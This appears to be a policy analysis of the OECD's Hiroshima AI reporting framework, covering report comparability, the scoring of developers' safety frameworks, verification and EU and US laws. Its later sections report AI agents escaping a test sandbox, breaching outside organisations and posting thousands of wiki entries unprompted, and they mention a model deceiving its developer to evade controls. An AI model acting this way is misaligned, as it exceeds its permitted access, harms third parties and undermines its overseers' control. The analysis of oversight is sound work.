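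Strict uniformity could also make different organisations look the same. Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same vision model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer and could harm patients if it is less accurate for darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned goods and could lose money to fraudsters who exploit its weaknesses. Both might tick "impact assessments" and "automated monitoring", but a reader would be wrong to infer that they were controlling the same risks.

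Open questions are not always easier for small firms. Stakeholders told Bogen and colleagues that deciding what to include and how to present it took time and could discourage companies. Small firms especially may lack the staff and policy knowledge to do this. A short list of clear questions can therefore help both small companies and people comparing reports.

Companies also have mixed feelings about comparison. Those with strong practices gain little reputation from a report if outsiders cannot tell that their work is better than a rival's, while those with weaker practices have reason to prefer vague questions. Ema and colleagues met objections when they suggested ranking or scoring the reports. Scoring the first round would have been unfair because the scores would partly have measured how each company chose to answer, but that is a reason to improve the questions before scoring the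 answers.

As a compromise, Bogen and colleagues propose a stable core based on the Hiroshima Process's principles, with modules that the OECD can update. They also suggest adding quantitative measures, short examples of good answers, and possibly a lighter version for organisations with limited capacity. Saeri and colleagues propose a similar design, in which companies would report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others matched to their sector and role. Sustainability reporting already handles differences between industries this way.

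In practice, the core could ask every organisation which AI systems its answers cover, which risks it considers most serious and what it does about each. A module for frontier developers could then replace the tick for red-teaming with a few fixed fields:

- the model and the dates of the tests;
- the number of outside testers and the hours they worked;
- the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the developer added safeguards;
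- any change that the developer made because of the results.

A transport operator would never see these fields. Its own module might include questions about which decisions staff can overrule and how quickly they can switch a system off.

Even with fixed fields, a developer could raise its number of testing hours by running easy tests, or lower its share of successful attacks by choosing weak attackers. Success rates are comparable only if developers use similar attacks, and the shared risk-assessment methods that G7 ministers have discussed could eventually help with that. Until then, readers could still use the fields to see whether a developer had spent eight hours on testing or 2,400.

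Timing is harder to reconcile with flexibility. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations could update their reports after a major incident, a large jump in capability or a new use of their systems, instead of on a rigid cycle. Readers would get important news sooner, but different organisations' reports would cover increasingly different dates. The OECD could get both timely news and comparable dates by asking for a short update after such events and a full report for the same quarter each year.

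The core would also have to stay the same in the next revision. If the OECD rewrites the main questions again for version 3.0, the reports that follow it will be as hard to compare with the 2026 reports as the 2026 reports are with those from 2025.

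## How good practice is identified

The G7 wants the reporting framework to help identify good practices and spread them to other organisations. Even if the reports were perfectly comparable, readers would learn only which practices are common. Somebody would still have to decide which ones are worth copying, since some are common only because they are cheap.

### Four grounds for calling a practice good

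To call a practice good is to recommend that others adopt it. People usually support that recommendation on one of four grounds.

| Ground | What it shows | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Many organisations do it | The practice is feasible | They may all have copied the same weak practice |
| Experts endorse it | People who know the field expect it to help | Nobody may have tested it |
| A standard requires it | A recognised body has written it down, so others can check for it | The drafters may have settled for what companies would accept |
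| Evidence shows that it reduces harm | It worked where somebody measured it | It may fail elsewhere, or against new threats |

These grounds can conflict. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign four responsibilities for the gravest risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these rules reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Companies in those industries often rely on internal auditors for assurance. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave seven of 12 AI developers a score of zero for the role of internal audit in their safety frameworks. Internal audit would therefore count as good practice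 if judged by the experience of other industries, but not if judged by what most AI developers commit to.

The strongest reason to call a practice good is evidence that it reduces harm, but for severe AI risks this evidence is nearly always indirect. A developer can count the dangerous answers that a filter blocks, but not the biological attacks it prevents, because such attacks are rare even without the filter. Direct evidence is easier to get for everyday harms. For example, a bank could compare how often its chatbot reveals customers' details before and after it changes the system.

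The OECD's analyses mostly supply the first ground. They describe what organisations report doing and, since 2026, how many report it.

### The first 20 reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in September 2025, describing the practices that organisations had reported under each of the questionnaire's themes. The OECD does not assess the content of the reports, as Ema and colleagues point out, so the analysis is a survey of what organisations say they do.

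An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, summarises the paper in ten findings. It gives frequencies in words such as "most", "many" and "a small number", so "most" of the 20 organisations could mean anywhere from 11 to 19.

**Risk evaluation.** Organisations combined numerical measures with expert judgement, and many used red-teaming or AI tools that test other AI systems. Larger companies tended to look at risks to society as a whole, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller ones concentrated on their own sectors, according to the OECD's earlier reading of the first 19 reports. In its press release on the September analysis, the OECD also judged the larger technology firms' practices to be "more advanced", without explaining what makes a practice advanced. A small company that uses one AI tool may not need tests as elaborate as a frontier developer's.

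Organisations that develop highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they add safeguards. The summary mentions no other group that had done so.

All of the first 19 organisations reported combining several kinds of safeguard. These included filtering training data, fine-tuning models, moderating model outputs and releasing systems in stages. Many organisations also used common cybersecurity practices, such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems.

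Layering safeguards is sensible, but how much it helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous request in ten. If the misses are independent, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same disguised wording fools all three, the figure could be close to one in ten. The company could truthfully report three layers in either case. Having layers also doesn't guarantee that they work. In tests of AI safeguards, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts still got through about half the time.

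Organisations described dedicated teams, specialised committees, board oversight and incident response plans. Several published updates about incidents or shared information about threats with other companies. The summary also reports "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures".

Claims like this one need an earlier measurement to compare with. The summary also says investment in AI safety is growing, but one round of reports can establish a trend only if the organisations gave figures for earlier years. According to Alliancy, Yasushi Masaki of the OECD said at the launch of version 2.0 that companies were increasingly formalising their risk management, though with significant differences in maturity. He may well be right, but the first round alone could not have established this.

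**Content provenance.** Most organisations told people when AI was involved, through their policies or the design of their products. Few used technical marking, though larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials (records attached to a file that state where it came from).

Provenance is the clearest example of why a common practice isn't necessarily the better one. A notice on a chatbot's page costs almost nothing and is enough for someone who is using the chatbot. But if that person generates a realistic photograph and posts it elsewhere, people who see it there won't see the notice. A watermark can stay in the image, although someone may be able to remove it. The two measures address different risks, and counting how many companies use each one would favour the cheaper measure. The count would also include companies that produce no images or video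 and have much less need for watermarks.

### The 31 reports under version 2.0

The OECD is analysing the 2026 reports in a series of short articles, with a longer analysis to follow. The first article, published on 23 November 2026, gives an overview of who reported and how they manage risk. The second, published on 1 December, shows how many organisations use particular practices for governing AI agents. In the table, the first percentage is out of only the organisations that build or deploy agents, and the second is out of all 31.

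| What organisations reported | Number | Share of the 26 with agents | Share of all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or deploying agents | 26 | 100% | 84% |
| Specific practices for identifying agents' risks | 20 | 77% | 65% |
| How they handle agents in managing risk over a system's life | 16 | 62% | 52% |
| Assessing the whole system around the agent | 8 | 31% | 26% |

The 26 use agents on very different scales, from a handful for internal research to agents in thousands of product releases.

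The OECD wrote the December article to identify "common practices and gaps". It can find common practices by counting, but to call a missing practice a gap, it must first decide that organisations should have it. The OECD makes a similar judgement when it describes the eight organisations that assess the whole system as going further than the rest. Fewer than a third of organisations with agents do this, so the judgement can't be based on how common the practice is. The OECD's reason is that agents make the interactions between people, procedures and technology more dynamic and consequential. This expert argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the eight organisations have had fewer accidents.

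One of the eight is a micro enterprise that checks which other tools each AI tool can reach and what the tool could do without human action. The check takes few resources and is easy to copy, but the OECD would leave it out if it recommended only what most organisations do.

The two rounds allow few comparisons. The OECD asks directly about agents in version 2.0, so the 77% figure has no counterpart in 2025. Even where the subject is unchanged, the imprecise wording of the first analysis makes comparison difficult. If 80% of organisations now tell people when AI is involved, that could be a rise or a fall from "most" in 2025, which could mean anything from 55% to 95%.

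### Capability thresholds as a hard case

Counting how many organisations follow a practice works worst when few need it but it matters a great deal for those few. Capability thresholds are an example. A public transport operator is not training a model that might help build a biological weapon, so it has no reason to decide what it would do if its model had that ability.

Four of the 20 organisations in the 2025 analysis were frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If only these four used thresholds, the share would be 20%, and the practice would seem uncommon. If the same four were the only users among the 31 organisations in 2026, the share would fall to 13%, although no developer had stopped using thresholds. Thresholds will seem less common as more schools and small businesses join.

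The OECD could correct this by counting only the organisations to which a practice applies, as it did for agents, where it used 26 organisations rather than 31. For thresholds, counting every model developer would be too broad, since that would include a company that trains a small transcription model. The OECD would have to decide which models are capable enough to need thresholds, perhaps by training compute or test results.

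With the right denominator, the share might rise from 20% to 100%. Even a share of 100% would show only that thresholds are normal among frontier developers, so the other three grounds still matter.

Standards support setting thresholds, since it is one of the Seoul commitments. Experts agree less on the details. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) say thresholds could be used to determine when extra assessment or mitigation is needed, but that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Three of the six researchers worked at the OECD, including Perset, who co-wrote the analysis of the first 20 reports.

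The details matter because developers' thresholds differ so much in precision. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the 12 developers they studied had almost no numerical thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help from a model would count as meaningful. OpenAI was more precise about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds is an improvement as large as that from its model o1 to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Outsiders could still disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold, but they would know what the criterion was.

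Direct evidence that thresholds work would have to show that a model reached a threshold, that the developer then added the safeguard it had promised, and that the safeguard worked. Developers could report all three, but until several do, the case for thresholds depends on reasoning and on standards. That is enough to recommend them, because deciding in advance what to do takes a frontier developer little effort, and deciding under commercial pressure after a dangerous result is likely to go worse. But the thresholds should be ones that outsiders can understand and that trigger a named response, because a developer with a vague threshold may be able to release almost anything.

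Some frontier developers have also written rules that let them treat a practice as acceptable because it is common. Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's framework had a comparable clause.

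Strict safeguards on a model prevent less harm if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. But if each developer adjusts to its least careful rival, safeguards can weaken across the industry without anyone deciding that they should. An annual count of common practices would then record the weaker safeguards as normal.

### The catalogue of tools

The OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI is meant to help practices spread. Suppose a large bank reports that it tests its chatbot for leaks of personal data. A smaller bank learns that it should test too, but not how to do it. If the large bank refers to a tool in the catalogue, the smaller one can look it up and try it. According to the OECD, several participants in the first round were already contributing to the catalogue.

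Since organisations can propose their own tools, an entry alone shows that a tool exists and that somebody wants others to know about it, but not that it reduces harm. Counting how many reports mention each entry wouldn't help much either, since a tool might be popular only because it is free or comes from a well-known company.

Metrics have more potential, because organisations can use them to produce evidence that a practice works. For example, an organisation can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers before and after adding a filter, to see whether the filter made it safer. The OECD could encourage organisations to attach such results to the catalogue's entries, with the date and the system tested. If a filter had reduced leaks at one bank from 40 to three in 1,000 attempts, another bank would have a reason to try it. Ten such results would be a better reason to adopt the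 filter than 100 users who had reported none.

### The dispute over ranking

At the Tokyo consultation on 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants a set of criteria for evaluating reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. Organisations that had reported raised the same objection with the OECD. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, they argued that ranking could penalise honesty and deter others from taking part.

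Both fears are reasonable in a voluntary scheme. A company that reports its weaknesses could rank below one that never looked for any. A company that expects a low rank can also choose not to report, which would leave readers with less information than before.

Ema and colleagues came to share the concern, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. If a ranking rewarded the number of safeguards, for example, companies would have reason to describe one safeguard as three. The researchers want any evaluation to consider an organisation's industry and cultural context, and suggest that outside audits could be done separately from the framework.

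Bogen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the framework becomes more valuable once readers can distinguish the "best in class" from organisations that have much to improve. Companies may resist comparison, they note, because it would expose gaps in their own practices, though such objections can also be sincere.

Sharing best practices without judging anyone's is also difficult. Ema and colleagues hope the framework will help spread best practices, and they planned to write guidance on good practices for each audience, which requires them to prefer some practices to others.

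The OECD could avoid most of the conflict by judging practices rather than companies. It could recommend that developers test safeguards in every language they support, and quote a company's report that explains how, without scoring that company or naming those that test only in English. The examples of good answers that Bogen and colleagues propose would come close to this. They also want the OECD to ask more pointed questions, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who decides in high-risk situations. They suggest that civil society groups could find a way to recognise companies with thorough reports and robust governance.

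The drawback of this compromise is that a hospital choosing between two developers can't learn from a collection of good examples which one is safer. Outsiders don't need the companies' consent to attempt that comparison, and several have done so.

### Scoring frontier developers' safety frameworks

The most detailed attempt to identify good practice is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, the non-profit that also helped shape the Hiroshima questionnaire. They scored the safety frameworks that 12 developers had published under the Seoul commitments, but not the companies' Hiroshima reports.

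They used 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- identifying risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet;
- analysing them, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable;
- treating them, which means choosing mitigation measures and checking that they work;
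- governing the process, including who decides and who audits.

Each developer received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on every criterion. A score of 0 means the developer's framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject reasonably but with important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. The researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of 12 developers).

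| Developer | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
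| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is the most useful for finding good practice. It describes an imaginary developer that has copied the best existing answer to each criterion. This developer would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where it would score 75% and the median developer scores 20%.

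Some of the best answers come from developers with low total scores. Cohere is last overall, but it has the clearest process for deciding which risks are most likely and severe. xAI has the lowest score for treating risks, but its framework sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. The researchers consider this the best published example of its kind. Naver, second from last, promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

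This method can also identify a good practice that only one developer has. Only Anthropic's framework describes in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion is zero. Stelling and colleagues recommend the practice because other high-risk industries rely on it, though counting how many developers have adopted it would rule it out.

The exact order of the companies is less reliable. The researchers chose to weight the four groups equally, which affects who comes first. Without the governance group, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic 29%, while G42 would fall from third to fifth. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Another scoring project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta is a point ahead in this ranking. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit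 commitments in the frameworks, while other projects included evidence such as safety research and model documentation.

The researchers also acknowledge more basic limits. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a developer could score well by defining its thresholds clearly but setting them far too high. A company may also do more than it publishes, or less. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The scores are also becoming outdated. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored 34%.

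At least six of the 12 developers have also filed a Hiroshima report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The two documents can give opposite impressions of the same company. Anthropic has the highest score here, but answered nearly every question in its 2025 Hiroshima report with a link. Microsoft scored 18% here, but filed the longest Hiroshima report of that round. If Ema and colleagues had ranked the first reports by how fully they answered the questions, Microsoft might have placed far above Anthropic. This supports the companies' view that ranking Hiroshima reports could mislead, at least while the reports vary so much in form.

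The scores give less support to the fear that judging developers penalises candour, because Stelling and colleagues reward detail. Amazon scored 74% for its measures against model theft, which it describes over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero. Under criteria like these, developers do worst by disclosing nothing. Scoring results, such as the number of successful attacks, would discourage candour because developers could then improve their scores by testing less.

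Developers also cannot avoid this kind of scoring by staying out of a voluntary scheme. Meta and xAI have filed no Hiroshima report, but their frameworks are public, and California now requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. The argument that ranking deters participation is therefore much weaker for safety frameworks than for the OECD's questionnaire.

Of the four grounds, these scores rest on expert opinion and standards from other industries. The researchers say that closing the gap between 18% and 54% could make AI substantially safer. This assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk, which nobody has yet shown. Aviation's rules came from studying decades of accidents, but some of the harms that frontier developers plan for have never happened.

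A search for the best existing answer also cannot find a practice that no developer has adopted. None of the 12 developers scored above 10% for setting a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeeding. A developer with such a target could test its safeguards and report whether they met it, which would begin to provide the evidence that the other three grounds cannot.

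## Whether reported practices can be checked

When a developer reports that its safeguards met a target it set itself, readers still have to trust the developer. Verification means that someone other than the reporting organisation checks whether a practice exists and works as described. The OECD does not verify the reports it publishes, but officials in the EU and some US states now have legal powers over similar claims by frontier developers.

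### Four degrees of checking

Suppose a developer reports that the AI agents it tests cannot reach the internet. An outsider could check this claim to four degrees.

| Check | What the checker does | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Confirms that the developer answered the question | The developer made the claim |
| Documents | Opens the testing policy that the developer cites | A policy exists |
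| Audit | Examines network settings and logs from a sample of tests | The block worked in those tests |
| Inspection | Demands the same records by law and penalises false claims | The block worked, or the developer pays |

Only audits and inspections verify the practice. A developer could pass the other two checks with a well-written policy that its engineers ignore.

Audits vary in depth. SOC 2, a common type of audit report on security controls, comes in two versions. In one, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In the other, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

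An auditor's chance of finding a faulty test also depends on the size of the sample. If a developer misconfigures 2% of its tests, an auditor who examines 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding a faulty one (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). Examining 150 would raise the chance to about 95%. Readers who know only that an audit took place can't tell how likely it was to find such faults.

### What the OECD checks

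According to the OECD's questions and answers for participants, its staff check that each organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question, and that links and other supporting materials open. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so a link can pass the check without supporting the answer that cites it. For accuracy, the OECD relies on each organisation to attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge.

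Anthropic's 2025 report shows how little these checks require. On insider threats, Anthropic referred readers to a section of its Transparency Hub called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". By 23 July 2026, the closest matching section on the page was called "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and none of its eight items mentioned insider threats. Anthropic may well still have a programme to detect them, but readers can no longer find it by following the reference. The answer would still pass the OECD's check because the page still opens.

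The OECD lists organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire on its website, with their names and logos, under the Hiroshima brand. It states that a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or AI systems, or certify that the organisation complies with the Code. A listing therefore shows only that a developer made the commitment and submitted a complete questionnaire.

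After publication, the OECD may also ask for supporting information that it will not publish, or for an extra submission between annual reports. It may delist an organisation that ignores such a request, knowingly gives inaccurate information, or acts out of line with its report. Delisting is the heaviest penalty and means removal from a web page. The OECD's rules do not say who would investigate. Since its staff do not assess the substance of reports, they would probably depend on a journalist, a whistleblower or a regulator to find discrepancies.

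Bogen and colleagues found that most of the first 24 reports did not clearly separate practices already in use from planned ones, which would also have made checking hard. An auditor can test a safeguard only once it is in use. If a report doesn't say whether it is, the company can answer later criticism by saying that it was describing its intentions. The OECD could fix this by asking for the date each important safeguard came into use.

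### What the law requires of frontier developers

Frontier developers have legal duties regardless of what they file with the OECD. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers can follow the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the rules on the most serious risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act.

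California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these three regimes with the OECD's.

| Regime | What developers disclose | To whom | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Practices across the organisation | The public | OECD staff, for completeness and working links | Removal from the list |
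| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A safety framework, a report on each model's risks, and serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office, with some summaries for the public | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a transparency report with each new model, critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public for the first two, the state's Office of Emergency Services for the rest | The attorney general, who can sue, but nobody inspects routinely | Up to $1 million per violation |
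| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, the state for incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general able to sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on auditing by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The EU's code already calls for signatories to have outside evaluators test their models in most cases, but testing a model is different from auditing whether a company follows its own procedures. An evaluator might find that a model can write dangerous code without learning whether the developer restricts who can use the model.

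The Commission has the strongest powers of the authorities in the table. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so large developers there probably have more to fear from the publicity than from the fine.

California does, however, prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The prohibition isn't limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so it appears to cover statements in a Hiroshima report. A frontier developer could then face a penalty in California for a false answer that the OECD had published without checking.

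SB 53 may also have produced information that voluntary reporting had not. In November 2025, seven months after Anthropic filed its first Hiroshima report, the Future of Life Institute said in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it had found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at the company. In December, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it responds to safety incidents. The timing suggests that the law prompted the document, although Anthropic could have been planning it anyway.

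But stronger checks do not always give the public more information, and customers may benefit from an inspection without seeing its findings. The EU's AI Office receives developers' full reports in confidence. California also keeps incident reports confidential, but its emergency office must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor at each company. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor would breach the accord without breaking the law.

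The list of signatories matters for the OECD because it includes Meta and xAI, which have never filed a Hiroshima report. Both companies stayed out of a scheme with no auditing but have now accepted an outside auditor, at least in principle. Their choices suggest that frontier developers won't necessarily join a scheme because it omits verification, or refuse one because it requires it. The companies may have signed mainly because the president asked them to, an incentive the OECD cannot reproduce.

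How much the public gains will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. An auditor that reports only to a company's board can help the board find problems, but its findings would not inform a hospital choosing between two models.

### Whether one report can serve several regimes

Companies hope to write a single description of their practices that will serve every country, and the OECD (2026) gives them some encouragement. It says version 2.0 supports consistency by aligning with the Code, other voluntary commitments and widely used approaches to risk management.

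The OECD states in its disclaimer that participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks". A developer therefore cannot meet its legal duties in the EU or California just by submitting its Hiroshima report there.

A weaker version is true, because the regimes cover many of the same subjects. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, attributes the similarities partly to a common origin, since the OECD's AI Principles influenced both the Code and the EU's AI Act. The greatest overlap is in questions about:

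- which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards;
- how the developer protects its model weights;
- whether outsiders test its models;
- who decides whether to release a model;
- how the developer detects and responds to incidents.

A frontier developer could adapt the same paragraphs for several governments, but it would still need separate documents. A Hiroshima report covers an organisation's practices, usually once a year, whereas the EU wants a report on each model and California wants one with each new release. Incident reports are due within days. The OECD also tells participants to leave out confidential and proprietary data, which a regulator may need to judge whether a safeguard works.

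Anthropic labels each section of its Transparency Hub with the voluntary commitments it addresses, such as the Code, the Seoul commitments and the Trusted Tech Alliance. For SB 53 and other legal requirements, it names a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on "systemic risk", the EU's term, and "critical safety incidents", California's term, so OpenAI seems to use one document for both laws. That document is separate from the Hiroshima report.

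The OECD has had more success in connecting its questionnaire to other voluntary schemes. Version 2.0 refers to the Seoul commitments in its question about severe risks. It also includes a checkbox on multilingual testing, taken from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitment, under which developers promise to evaluate their models in a range of languages and cultural contexts. A company that made both commitments could use its Hiroshima report to describe how it keeps them, which would save some work, mostly in reporting on promises that nobody enforces.

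### The 2026 incidents as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. Both companies had described their approach to secure testing in their 2025 reports, and the incidents show that readers could not rely on those descriptions to tell whether testing was secure in practice.

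OpenAI wrote that it tested in "environments which meet high security standards", with access restricted to approved users, audit logs and security monitoring. It said it used these environments for unreleased models, sensitive data and red-team exercises that needed a controlled setting "to avoid leakage or unintended exposure". It also said that it monitored advanced agents in real time to enforce safe behaviour.

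Anthropic again referred readers to its hub. A week before the company disclosed the breaches, the hub's section on security during testing described two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. Anthropic ran internal evaluations on its own infrastructure and, where possible, prevented storage of content from external evaluations.

Both companies mainly described how they protected their models and data from people. Neither explained how it kept its models from harming outside systems, for example by limiting which websites an agent under test could reach.

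An expert looking for such limits would have noticed that neither company mentioned them in its answers, and might have asked why. But nobody could have predicted the breaches from that omission. In version 1, the OECD asked only when and how testing takes place in secure environments, so either company might have had limits that it did not describe. Few readers would have thought to ask about them, because agents were much less capable in April 2025, when both companies filed their reports.

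The OECD asked a better question in version 2.0, which it launched about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Its list of security measures for testing includes isolating the network, restricting outbound internet access to permitted sites, and disabling or simulating capabilities that could do serious damage. A developer that goes through this list has to consider the danger to outsiders. If a developer leaves those boxes empty, readers can ask a more precise question.

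OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to isolate them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A developer whose sandbox had such a weakness could still truthfully tick "isolated and secure test environments", so the tick would not reveal it. Someone would have to try to escape the sandbox to find the weakness, and a useful report would include who tried, when and whether they succeeded.

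### Learning about incidents afterwards

In its 2025 answers on incident handling, OpenAI said it logged significant incidents, investigated their root causes and kept records for internal audits and security certifications. It kept more discretion over what to tell outsiders, saying it would share information "when appropriate", including public posts about incidents with a broader impact, and would balance transparency against security and confidentiality.

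The public first learned of the July breach from Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, and a report from April 2025 could not have mentioned it. In the opening section of version 2.0, the OECD asks how organisations use incident reports, who can receive them and what type of information they share. It doesn't ask for a list of incidents, so a developer could answer these questions accurately in a new report without mentioning even its worst failure of the year.

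The OECD could use its existing power to request extra submissions. After a confirmed breach, for example, it could ask the developer to publish a short account within 30 days of what failed and what it had changed. This would help readers most with incidents that developers have no legal duty to report, of which there may be many.

In one example, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had treated this as misalignment but handled the Hugging Face breach as a traditional security incident. The EU's code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode did not clearly fall into either category. OpenAI later said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour and promised to publish a framework within weeks.

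California's SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly, and agents could break into several companies without meeting the definition. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

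A company's governance can also change between reports. OpenAI's 2025 answers relied heavily on its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding which models need extra safeguards. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and given the work to other groups. That entry, from the OECD's incident monitor, is a machine-written summary of news coverage and does not represent the OECD's official views. The framework can remain in place without the team, but anyone relying on the 2025 report would not know that the responsibility had moved. The OECD could link the monitor's entries to the reports of the companies involved, if someone checked the summaries first.

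### Participation against accountability

One argument for leaving reports unverified is that a common audit would require governments to agree on a standard and on who may apply it, which a questionnaire does not. Organisations from 11 countries have filed reports, and their governments disagree on how to regulate AI. The United States declined to join the other G7 members' statement in October 2026. A second argument is that a firm with eight employees may be unable to pay an auditor's fees, so a compulsory audit could drive out many of the small organisations that version 2.0 attracted.

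Supporters can also argue that companies are more candid when nobody is checking, because a company that expects an inspector to use its answers against it has reason to let its lawyers remove any admissions.

The evidence that the absence of checks makes companies candid is much weaker than the evidence that it encourages them to participate. Candid reports should contain some awkward facts, but these reports rarely gave error rates, and Bogen and colleagues found that some frontier developers stayed vague about how their policies worked in practice. Confidentiality probably encourages candour more than the absence of checks does, but the Hiroshima framework doesn't offer it.

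Critics say that unverified claims cannot support accountability. A company is accountable only if someone can show when its claims are false and it faces consequences for making them. Saeri and colleagues describe the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

A public claim can support some accountability even if nobody audits it, though the critics are right about most of the reports companies have written. Suppose a developer had written in 2025 that agents under test could connect only to sites on an approved list. A breach of an outside company would have been strong evidence that the claim was false or that the list had failed. OpenAI instead referred to "high security standards", which it said were its own internal standards. An outsider could not show that this was false, even after the breach.

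More specific questions would therefore help even without verification, and the OECD could ask them without a new law. Such questions may be enough for schools, transport operators and small firms. The argument for leaving frontier developers' answers unverified is weaker. These developers already face legal checks in the EU and California, and several have agreed to an external auditor under the accord. They can also afford audits, and their mistakes can harm people who never chose to use their products.

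### Marking the audited parts of a report

Bogen and colleagues propose a compromise in which readers could see whether an independent auditor has checked any part of a report and, if so, who did the audit, when, and what it found. Organisations without an audit could still take part.

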